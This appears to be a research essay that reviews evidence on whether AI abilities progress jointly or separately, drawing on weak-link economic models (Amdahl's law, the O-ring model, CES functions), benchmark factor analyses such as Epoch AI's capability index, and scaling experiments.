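AI models have improved most on long tasks. In 2025, AISI wrote that people still had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, and that METR's trend pointed to models completing month-long software tasks by 2030, at a 50% success rate. The current horizon is about a week, and a working month is about two doublings longer, so at METR's latest pace models would reach it in mid-2027.

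AI has become better at original insight in mathematics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that it reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025, when it also co-authored new proofs. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, and METR's open-ended task gives little sign that this progress has carried over to research that is harder to check.

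AISI's example of messy surroundings was an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. OpenAI's agents have had uneven success at the company's own research, which suggests that this limit has since moved more for some activities than for others.

Reliability and adaptability have improved less. AI as Normal Technology reports that Narayanan's team found reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while accuracy rose dramatically. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that developers still released models in a more or less frozen state (Observer, 2026). In Epoch AI's board-game experiment, models barely improved with practice.

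Such uneven progress is good evidence that abilities can advance separately, but weaker evidence that each has its own limit, because Heitmann and colleagues attribute much of the progress on all these limitations to more compute. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes improvement in every kind of ability that the institute tested. Most of the people AISI interviewed thought that larger language models would be enough to automate most mental work, so its list may leave out obstacles that more sceptical researchers would have named.

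### Whether developers can get round a limit

A shortage slows progress only if developers can't replace the missing input with something else. A developer that lacks data can use compute to generate practice problems, or look for algorithms that learn more from each example. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. For an ability A that depends equally on compute C and real-world data D, a standard formula is

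A = (½C^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose compute (C) and data (D) both start at 1, and compute then grows a hundredfold while data stays the same. If the two inputs are perfect substitutes, A grows about 50-fold. If σ is 1, it grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and more compute can't raise it past double. If the inputs can't replace each other at all, A doesn't grow.

The value of σ probably differs between abilities. It should be high for mathematics, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers, and low for testing medicines, because clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. In these terms, Cotra thinks σ could be fairly high for legal work, while Narayanan expects it to be low for most jobs outside the lab. Erdil admits that nobody has settled how well research effort can replace compute and data. He gave about a 10%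 chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least several months without much growth in compute.

Another reason for doubt is that AI keeps gaining abilities that people had said were blocked. In 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu listed coherence over long tasks among the abilities AI lacked. If METR's week-long horizon counts, AI gained that ability in about a year and a half, half the time their count implied. Erdil could answer that METR mostly measures software tasks. In the interview, Erdil had already dismissed AI's victories at the strategy game StarCraft, which also requires long-term planning, as success in one narrow setting.

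That is a fair answer, but people can give it for almost any new ability, and then nothing would count against the view. Tests named in advance, such as Besiroglu's unfamiliar video game and Narayanan's lab-trained wedding planner, are more useful because they are harder to explain away.

Limited adaptability may matter more than the other limits. A model that could learn on the job as people do would gather its own experience in law, accounting or laboratory work, so developers wouldn't have to build a training process for each. Some experts interviewed by UK AISI thought that AI could not automate most mental work without this ability. If they are right, one advance in adaptability could ease several other limits at once, and AI could suddenly improve at many tasks even though a different limit had seemed to hold back each ability.

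## The case that the weakest ability sets the pace until its limit gives way

A sudden gain can come from an advance that eases only one limit. If a piece of work needs five abilities and AI already has four, it can do the work once the limit on the fifth is removed. On this view abilities are separate, as Hanson and Narayanan think, but the usefulness of AI grows in sudden jumps, because AI can't do a new kind of work until the weakest ability it requires is good enough.

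### Reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes described this pattern in the growth of electric power between 1880 and 1930. He used "reverse salient" for a part of a system that has fallen behind and holds back the rest, borrowing the military word for a bulge in a front. Thomas Edison's first networks used low-voltage direct current, which was expensive to send far. A three-wire design reduced the cost, but the problem remained until engineers turned to alternating current. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that inventors and businesses knew what the obstacles were at the time and concentrated on them. Some obstacles weren't technical. Nervous small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years, according to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*.

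Ethan Mollick, who worked on the Boston Consulting Group experiment, applies Hughes's idea to AI in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing). His main example is slide decks. For over a year, language models had been able to do the intellectually demanding part, summarising a book and deciding what belonged on each slide, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw a whole slide, including the words, as a single picture. Google's NotebookLM combined it with a language model and made decks in almost any style Mollick asked for, so better image generation suddenly made the language models' existing abilities useful for this task.

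A neglected ability may improve quickly once developers start working on it. Researchers usually try the easiest improvements first, so progress is fast at the start and slows as those run out. Mollick says AI's mathematical ability rose rapidly once its weakness at math became an obvious barrier. If this is typical, an ability can stand still for years, improve a lot in a short time, and then level off.

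Sudden gains in separate abilities can produce either steady or abrupt progress, depending on how the work combines those abilities. Suppose ten abilities each score 20 out of 100, and each year a different one jumps to 80. The average rises by six points a year. But if the work needs all ten and is only as good as the weakest, its quality stays at 20 for nine years and reaches 80 in the tenth.

### The mathematics of weakest links

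In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl considered how much faster a program can run if only part of it speeds up. Let p be the fraction of the original time that this part took, and k the number of times faster it now runs. The overall speed-up S, now known as Amdahl's law, is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here 1 − p is the time the unimproved part still takes, and p/k is the time the improved part now takes, both as fractions of the original total.

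Suppose a project has five stages of one day each, and AI makes four of them 100 times faster but doesn't help with the fifth. The project then takes 1.04 days instead of five, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if those four stages took no time, the project would be only five times faster. Once AI makes the fifth stage 100 times faster too, the whole project becomes 100 times faster.

| Stages that AI has made 100 times faster | Days the project takes | Overall speed-up |
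|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 1 |
| One | 4.01 | 1.2 |
| Two | 3.02 | 1.7 |
| Three | 2.03 | 2.5 |
| Four | 1.04 | 4.8 |
| Five | 0.05 | 100 |

Every improvement saves the same 0.99 days, but the last one matters so much because only 1.04 days are left by then, whichever stage comes last. Separate bottlenecks can therefore mean slow progress for a long time and then a sudden gain.

However, the gain is sudden only if the last stage improves in one step. If its speed instead doubles every year, the overall speed-up rises from 4.8 to about 9, 17 and then 30 over three years. The case for sudden jumps therefore depends on the argument about bursts as well as Amdahl's law.

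Amdahl's law is about time. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, from 1993, is about quality. Its name comes from the rubber seal that failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, an accident that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also uses to explain weak links. A simple version of the model is

Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

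where Y is the expected value of the product, B is its value if everything goes perfectly, n is the number of tasks, and each q is the quality of one task on a scale from 0 to 1. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe, which isn't good enough.

Suppose a product takes ten tasks, and AI does the tenth with a quality of 0.5. If the other nine are at 0.9, raising the tenth to 0.99 increases Y from 19% to 38% of its maximum. If the other nine are already at 0.99, the same improvement increases Y from 46% to 90%. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor making the general point that making one link more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

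Economists use a more flexible formula when they want to vary how much damage a weak part does. It is the constant-elasticity function, which the previous section applied to compute and data. For n tasks it is

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is total output, each x is the amount of one task that gets done, and each a is that task's weight, with the weights adding up to one. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between tasks. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as more of that task gets done. The other tasks' terms remain and limit output. As σ approaches zero, Y approaches the smallest x, which is weakest-link production in the strict sense.

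Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this function to work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output grows by a factor of

G = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With their preferred elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. If that share were 95%, output would be about 3.6 times higher. At 99% it would be about 7 times higher, and at 100% it would have no upper limit.

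### How strong the weak links are

Past progress in computing fits this pattern. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti also find that the share of income businesses pay for computing fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing became cheap and plentiful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost. By this estimate, most growth came from using machines for more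 tasks, which fixed more of the weak links. The estimate is less reliable than the income figures because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated in each period.

The size of the effect depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how easily machines replace workers, and they argue that σ for tasks must be lower than the figure those studies measure. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for machines replacing workers. If σ for tasks were that high, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would multiply output by between 1.4 and 15, and at the top of that range weak links would hardly hold output back.

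In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates slowly if machines improve at their historical rate, and average income in 2060 is only 13% above the existing trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will happen sooner than the simulations allow, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026).

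In the slower simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always have to do 3% of them. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls back in the second. So if work depends on weak links, a long period of steady growth is little evidence of whether a jump is coming.

### Reorganising the work

All these formulas treat the list of tasks as fixed, but firms can change who does what. Such changes could make the gains smoother or more sudden.

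A firm normally gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper than a person. Jones and Tonetti show that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, since both ways of doing the task cost the same at that moment. The benefit comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Productivity jumps only if the machine goes from much worse than a person to much better before the firm can respond. A new AI model could cause such a jump more easily than a new tractor, because a developer can release it to everyone on the same day.

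*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes how gradual improvement can cause abrupt change. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI only drafts the report, the data scientist has to check it. If AI also finds and analyses the data, there is still only one report to check, so handing over the extra steps saves labour as long as AI rarely makes mistakes in them. A chain of ten steps works about 35% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance. A fairly small improvement can therefore lead a firm to hand over a whole block of work at once, including steps that people do better.

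Their evidence supports part of this. In real business processes, the steps that AI performs tend to come one after another, and AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. When the steps suited to AI are scattered through a process, firms use AI for fewer of them. This shows that firms' decisions about different steps depend on each other, but not that productivity jumped when firms reorganised.

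Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion from how workers divide their time. A worker who hands one task to a machine can spend longer on the others and do them better. In an invented example, a worker splits a day equally between four tasks, the quality of each equals the fraction of the day spent on it, and the qualities multiply. Each task has a quality of 0.25, so the product is about 0.004. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.2, the worker can spend a third of the day on each of the other three, which raises their quality to 0.33. The product nearly doubles, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may be worthwhile only when firms automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly.

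### People fill the gaps

A weak ability doesn't stop people from using the strong ones. One Useful Thing describes a project in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence. They finished in two days what would otherwise have taken roughly 12 years of work. The process still needed an expert because the model couldn't email scientists for unpublished data or open supplementary files, but most of the gain came before AI could do the whole job.

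The 4.8-fold speed-up in the five-stage project already assumes some help of this kind. A team of five specialists, each handling one stage, might finish one project a day. If AI speeds up the first four stages and everyone stays in place, the team still finishes one a day, because the fifth specialist can't work any faster. Output rises to nearly five a day only if the other four learn to do the fifth stage.

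The same is true of the constant-elasticity function. Suppose people start out equally good at every task, and machines then do 95% of the tasks in unlimited amounts. With σ at 0.3, output grows 3.6-fold if the displaced workers do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining 5%, each of those tasks gets 20 times as much labour, and output grows about 72-fold. Much of the gain therefore comes sooner if people move to the remaining tasks, but they have to be able to do that work, and an accountant can't easily take over from a surgeon.

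In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern, because companies would have strong reasons to work on the tasks that hold everything else back. Coey adds that AI might help people with those tasks before it can do them alone. Both effects would bring gains sooner, and they might make the final jump smaller because the weak ability would have less time to fall far behind.

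### The next bottleneck

Fixing one weak part often exposes another. Suppose a client also takes half a day to approve the result of the five-stage project, so that it originally takes 5.5 days. AI makes the five stages 100 times faster, but the approval still takes half a day, so the total falls to 0.55 days. A delay that hardly mattered at the start now limits the overall speed-up to 10-fold. One Useful Thing gives the example of drug development, where AI can suggest promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take as long as before. The new slide decks had a smaller problem of the same kind, since users couldn't edit the pictures.

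The last bottlenecks could also give way slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn from data that production generates. When tasks can't easily replace one another, investment in the model shifts towards the tasks with the least data, as Coey would expect. But even when machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, it might reach 10% after 10 years but 1% only after 100. Many small bottlenecks would then disappear gradually, rather than one last bottleneck whose removal changes everything. The result depends on machines learning task by task, so it might not hold for an AI model that could learn any job as quickly as a person.

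### A jump in output or a jump in ability

Useful output can jump without an unusually large advance in ability. In the five-stage project, AI makes each stage 100 times faster, one stage at a time. The output of finished projects at most doubles after each of the first four advances, then grows about 20-fold after the fifth.

Slide decks fit this description, since language models could already summarise and image generators had been improving for years. In 2021, Mollick asked for an image of an otter using wifi on a plane and got a much cruder picture than later models could make. One Useful Thing doesn't measure how much time the new decks saved, so they illustrate a lurch but are weak evidence of how large or common lurches are.

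The distinction matters for the views of Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes. If AI suddenly began to run companies, it might have crossed a general threshold, or it might only have gained the last ability that running a company requires. If it had crossed a general threshold, it should also improve suddenly at unrelated work, including work it was already doing fairly well, whereas gaining one ability should help only where that ability was the one missing. Better pictures made slide decks and illustrated documents more useful, but we have no reason to expect they made AI better at proving theorems.

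## What correlated test scores show

A new AI model that improves at one task usually improves at others too, although better image generation may not come with better mathematical proofs. Most researchers who have measured how closely scores on different benchmarks rise together find one large general factor. This factor is harder to explain, because models with high scores also tend to be newer, larger and more expensive.

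### How Epoch AI fits its index

The ECI has to compare models that never took the same tests. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and recent models get nearly everything right on the tests that suited GPT-2. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this with a single formula for the score of model m on benchmark b:

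score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. If α_b is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below.

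Only the scores are known at the start. A computer sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then adjusts them all to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. Models tested on several benchmarks allow all the models and benchmarks to be placed on one scale. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a harder one. The second benchmark is then one unit harder. Model B was not tested on the easy benchmark but scored 73% on the harder one, so B is two units more capable than A.

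The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scores of two models, which its *FAQ* gives as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 20-point gap between these models corresponds to about four doublings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer fitting method that gives every other model a range of plausible scores relative to these two.

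Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. The formula's capability estimates also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

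The good fit shows that treating AI ability as a single number usually does little harm, not that AI has only one ability. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and say that it is, strictly speaking, false. Where the predictions failed, models from the same company tended to have similar errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

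Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but recalculate each model's capability using only one subject's benchmarks. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, it does as well at mathematics as we'd expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

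### How researchers look for a general factor

Two older statistical methods can find several abilities if the scores support them. Both start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and usually rescale the columns to have the same average and spread.

In principal component analysis, each component is a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores. The first component uses the weights that make these sums vary most between models, with the squared weights adding up to one. Each later component follows the same rule but must also be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until the components account for all the variation.

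If there are p benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of r, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

For 12 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79, the first component explains 81% of the variance. With no correlation, it explains 8%, or one twelfth. A large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

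Factor analysis instead splits each score into a part that benchmarks share and a part that belongs to one benchmark:

score on benchmark j = λ_j f + e_j

Here f is the model's level on the shared factor, λ_j (the "loading") is how strongly benchmark j depends on it, and e_j is everything else, including luck. With standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The researcher fits the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations, and can add another factor if one leaves some correlations unexplained. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, prefer this method because a single erratic benchmark can distort a principal component.

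With either method, researchers have to decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis, a strict rule, keeps only factors larger than those in random tables of the same size. The looser Kaiser rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than one benchmark does. Maimon and colleagues combined the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variation, and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They named these after the tasks with the highest loadings, such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

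### One large factor and a few exceptions

Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when both benchmarks put the same models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Testing the same subject therefore makes fairly little difference to how closely two benchmarks' rankings agree.

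When Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI, the first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had high weights for office work and computer use, and negative ones for video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI reports that the five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. This pattern matches the errors Ho and colleagues found, but they used essentially the same data, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

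Other analyses find a larger first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from the same leaderboard for 96 model versions that had results on all 12 benchmarks, and the first component explained 79% of the variation. For comparison, the first component of human intelligence tests typically explains 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

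Earlier studies differed on the number of factors. As Zhu recounts, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. Ruan and colleagues, also in 2024, used several principal components to predict how models would do on other tasks, including agentic ones. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the samples were very different and a general factor can exist alongside smaller ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied Ruan's method to 19 reasoning tasks, and the first component always accounted for at least 73% of the variation.

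The smaller factors seem to carry some information. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a model's average score explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was similar for the other eight benchmarks. But with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse, the average did better than the three factors.

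A more striking exception is a visual puzzle in which the model has to find the missing piece of a pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on this puzzle had a correlation of only 0.09 with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. This is close to the test Burnham proposed for an unusual benchmark. But they tested only ten models, so the true correlation could be moderate. The puzzle's scores correlated strongly (0.87) with those on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, but only six models were compared. Standard collections of benchmarks may look one-dimensional partly because they contain few tests like these.

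### What a shared trend can do

Even a very high correlation can arise between abilities that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose developers get better at coding and at legal work every year, for unrelated reasons. A model's scores are

coding = T + e₁

law = T + e₂

where T depends only on the release date, and e₁ and e₂ are independent of T and of each other. If the variance of T is 9 and the variance of each e is 1, the correlation between coding and law is

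r = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

Among models released on the same day, T is the same and only e₁ and e₂ differ, so the correlation is 0. With ten abilities of this kind, the first component would account for 91% of the variation, even though improving one ability would do nothing for the others.

The correlation also depends on which years the researcher includes. If the models come from a period a third as long, the spread of T falls to a third, its variance falls from 9 to 1, and the correlation drops to 0.5. Epoch AI warns about this problem in its own data. METR's results run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests.

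*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a strong rank correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models. It also concludes that the data do not settle whether capability is one dimension or several, because too few models have taken the same tests.

Researchers can remove the trend over time by predicting each score from the model's release date and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A model then counts as good at coding if its coding score is higher than its release date predicts. Researchers can make the same adjustment for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values set during training). Size is a rough guide to how much compute was used to train the model.

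| Analysis | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | First component's share of variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 96 versions of models | Release date | First factor's share of what three factors explain | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Number of parameters | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

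If coding and law were typical, the average correlation would fall to about zero. It stayed well above that, so something besides the passage of time links the scores. The strength of that link is uncertain because Krakauer's sample is small and the plausible range for Zhu's 15-point drop runs from a 33-point drop to a 5-point rise. Both analyses also assumed that scores improve at a constant rate. If progress sped up, the adjusted scores would still contain part of the shared trend.

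Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in cost. A company may sell a large model alongside a small, cheap one, and the large one will usually be better at both coding and law. Kearns's adjustment for size accounts for some of this, but a developer with a large budget also buys better data, more practice problems and more staff, which a parameter count doesn't measure. The remaining correlation of 0.48 could come from a general ability or from this other spending.

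Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. In a simple factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation across tasks. Kearns's preferred version includes size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But the same split appeared when Kearns kept the S-shaped relationship and left size out, so the S-shape seems to have caused it. In Zhu's data, a similar change made the first factor larger. The number of abilities researchers find can therefore depend on technical choices that have nothing to do with how AI works.

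### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer thinks that the general factor peaked around the beginning of 2024 and that models have become more specialised since. Across four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they might have improved at mathematics more than at recalling facts.

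The later group had only four models, though, and Krakauer calls such results provisional. Models were also close to the maximum score on some of the benchmarks by then. When every model scores around 90%, the remaining differences are mostly luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another.

Krakauer also removed the first component from scores on five benchmarks and found that the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same number. The first component weighted all five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remaining scores have to add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The negative correlation is therefore little evidence that getting better at one kind of task makes models worse at others.

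Differences between particular pairs of tests may be more informative. After the same adjustment, competition mathematics was still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53). These correlations may reflect two groups of abilities, one for hard reasoning and one for carrying out routine steps. But the correlation between competition mathematics and science nearly disappeared among models released between April and September 2024, so it may have reflected how companies were training their models at the time.

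### Adding people to the scale

All these analyses compare AI models only with each other. An extension of the ECI published in September 2026 also included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and a single scale no longer worked.

People and models find different things hard. Average people get almost everything right on VPCT, a test of simple visual physics. Skilled people working outside their own field score 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, which is slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, scoring higher on GPQA Diamond than on VPCT. No single list of difficulties can fit both groups, because VPCT would have to be rated easier than GPQA Diamond to fit the people's scores and harder to fit those models' scores. Epoch AI points out that the ordinary ECI avoids this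 problem because its difficulties describe only how hard tasks are for AI.

The extension therefore gives each person or model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each benchmark has its own difficulty d, score g from pure guessing, and four positive weights a₁ to a₄, which set how much each ability counts. So a benchmark of abstract puzzles can depend mostly on one ability and a science exam mostly on another.

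In this formula, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version closer to weakest-link production, which multiplies a separate curve for each ability, but the calculation did not converge. We therefore can't tell from this work whether the benchmarks require several abilities at once.

The researchers compared versions by leaving out some scores and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each version assigned to those scores. The four-ability version beat the one-ability version by about 1,000 on this measure (with a standard error of 33) and a three-ability version by 191, both large margins. But some of the improvement over a single ability probably comes from including people as well as AI models, so we can't use it to determine how many abilities separate AI models from each other.

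Only 6% of the cells in the table contain a score, and the average person or model has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of abilities. The researchers then added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new model is probably better than the previous one in its family. With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but they still produced two different estimates of people's levels on those abilities, and both fit the scores equally well.

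| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI models, according to six runs | According to the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Above average people; reach experts in spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028 | Still below average people |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, hard mathematics | Above every group of people | Almost the same |
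| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | Reach skilled generalists in summer 2026 and pass committees of experts by mid-2027 | Pass every group soon |
| Older question answering | Reading and general knowledge | No forecast, because the best models never took these tests | No forecast |

These dates assume that the trend of the previous year and a half continues in a straight line. Their 95% ranges span several more years, and far more for agentic capabilities. In science, every model since 2023 has been ahead of every group of people by this measure, but that probably reflects how many facts models can recall more than their ability to do research.

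The different dates are good evidence of jaggedness, but they don't show that the abilities move separately. Suppose a model gains 10 points a year in each of two abilities, and people start 10 points ahead in one and 30 points ahead in the other. The model catches up after one year in the first and three years in the second. The assumption about model families can also make abilities appear to rise together, because it pushes a new model's estimated abilities upwards where scores are missing.

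### From correlation to cause

A general factor can summarize correlations between test scores without being an ability that causes them. Krakauer traces this distinction through more than a century of research on human intelligence. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that one general intelligence explains why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson suggested instead that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities, much like Hanson's modules.

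AI models' scores can also correlate for reasons that have no close human equivalent. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, decide which skills to pay for, and know which benchmarks customers will look at. In Burnham's "contingent" world, these decisions could produce the whole general factor. Kearns refers to capabilities as causes of scores in parts of the thesis, but accepts that this kind of data can't establish that they are.

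High correlations rule out extreme specialization by AI companies. If one company had improved only coding and another only legal work, their models would rank differently on the two, and the correlation among models of the same age would be low. Companies seem to have specialized only mildly, as with Claude. A few benchmark results are therefore usually enough to estimate a new model's scores on similar tests. These estimates would be less reliable if developers changed their priorities, since abilities that had risen together only because companies funded all of them could then improve at different rates.

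Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gains. Suppose five successive models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 at coding, and 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 at legal work. The correlation is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all the variation in both scores. But legal work has hardly improved, and it would hold back any job that needed both skills. A strong general factor can therefore exist alongside a severe bottleneck. We would also need an experiment, not just these scores, to tell whether the improvement in coding contributed anything to the improvement in legal work.

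## Whether different abilities need different inputs

Researchers can better identify what makes each ability improve by training copies of one model in different ways and then measuring each ability. If extra text improves a model's coding but hardly improves its recall of facts, those abilities depend on different inputs, even if their scores rise together in finished products. Most of these experiments use small models that anyone can download, because training many copies of a leading model would cost too much.

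### Model size, data and thinking time

A developer with a fixed amount of compute for pretraining can use it for a larger model or for more text. The usual approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × p × t

where compute is the number of arithmetic operations, p is the number of parameters, and t is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. With 6 × 10^18 operations, a developer can train a model of 500 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, or one of 1 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens.

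In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues looked for the best way to split compute between model size and training text, both for knowledge questions, such as trivia, and for coding. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest, and estimated the best model size for each ability at each budget. Knowledge benefited more from a larger model, and coding from more text. They found the same pattern on datasets they had set aside until they had formed their hypothesis.

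The mix of training text could have caused this, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained more models at the smallest budget with different mixes. Adding code increased the best model size for coding, but at equal shares of relevant text, knowledge still needed a larger model than coding did. They suspect that facts are harder to compress. For example, a few rules of Python apply to millions of programs, but knowing one country's capital doesn't help anyone remember another's.

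These results show that knowledge and coding benefit from different mixes of inputs, but not that each has its own limit. More compute improved both. Data could also partly replace compute, since adding enough code to the mix improved coding more than moving up to the next compute budget did. The best model size also seems to depend less on which text is used to measure progress as compute grows, varying by over 30% at the smallest budget but by little more than 10% at the largest ones. The study also uses coding as a proxy for reasoning in general, and it may not be a good one.

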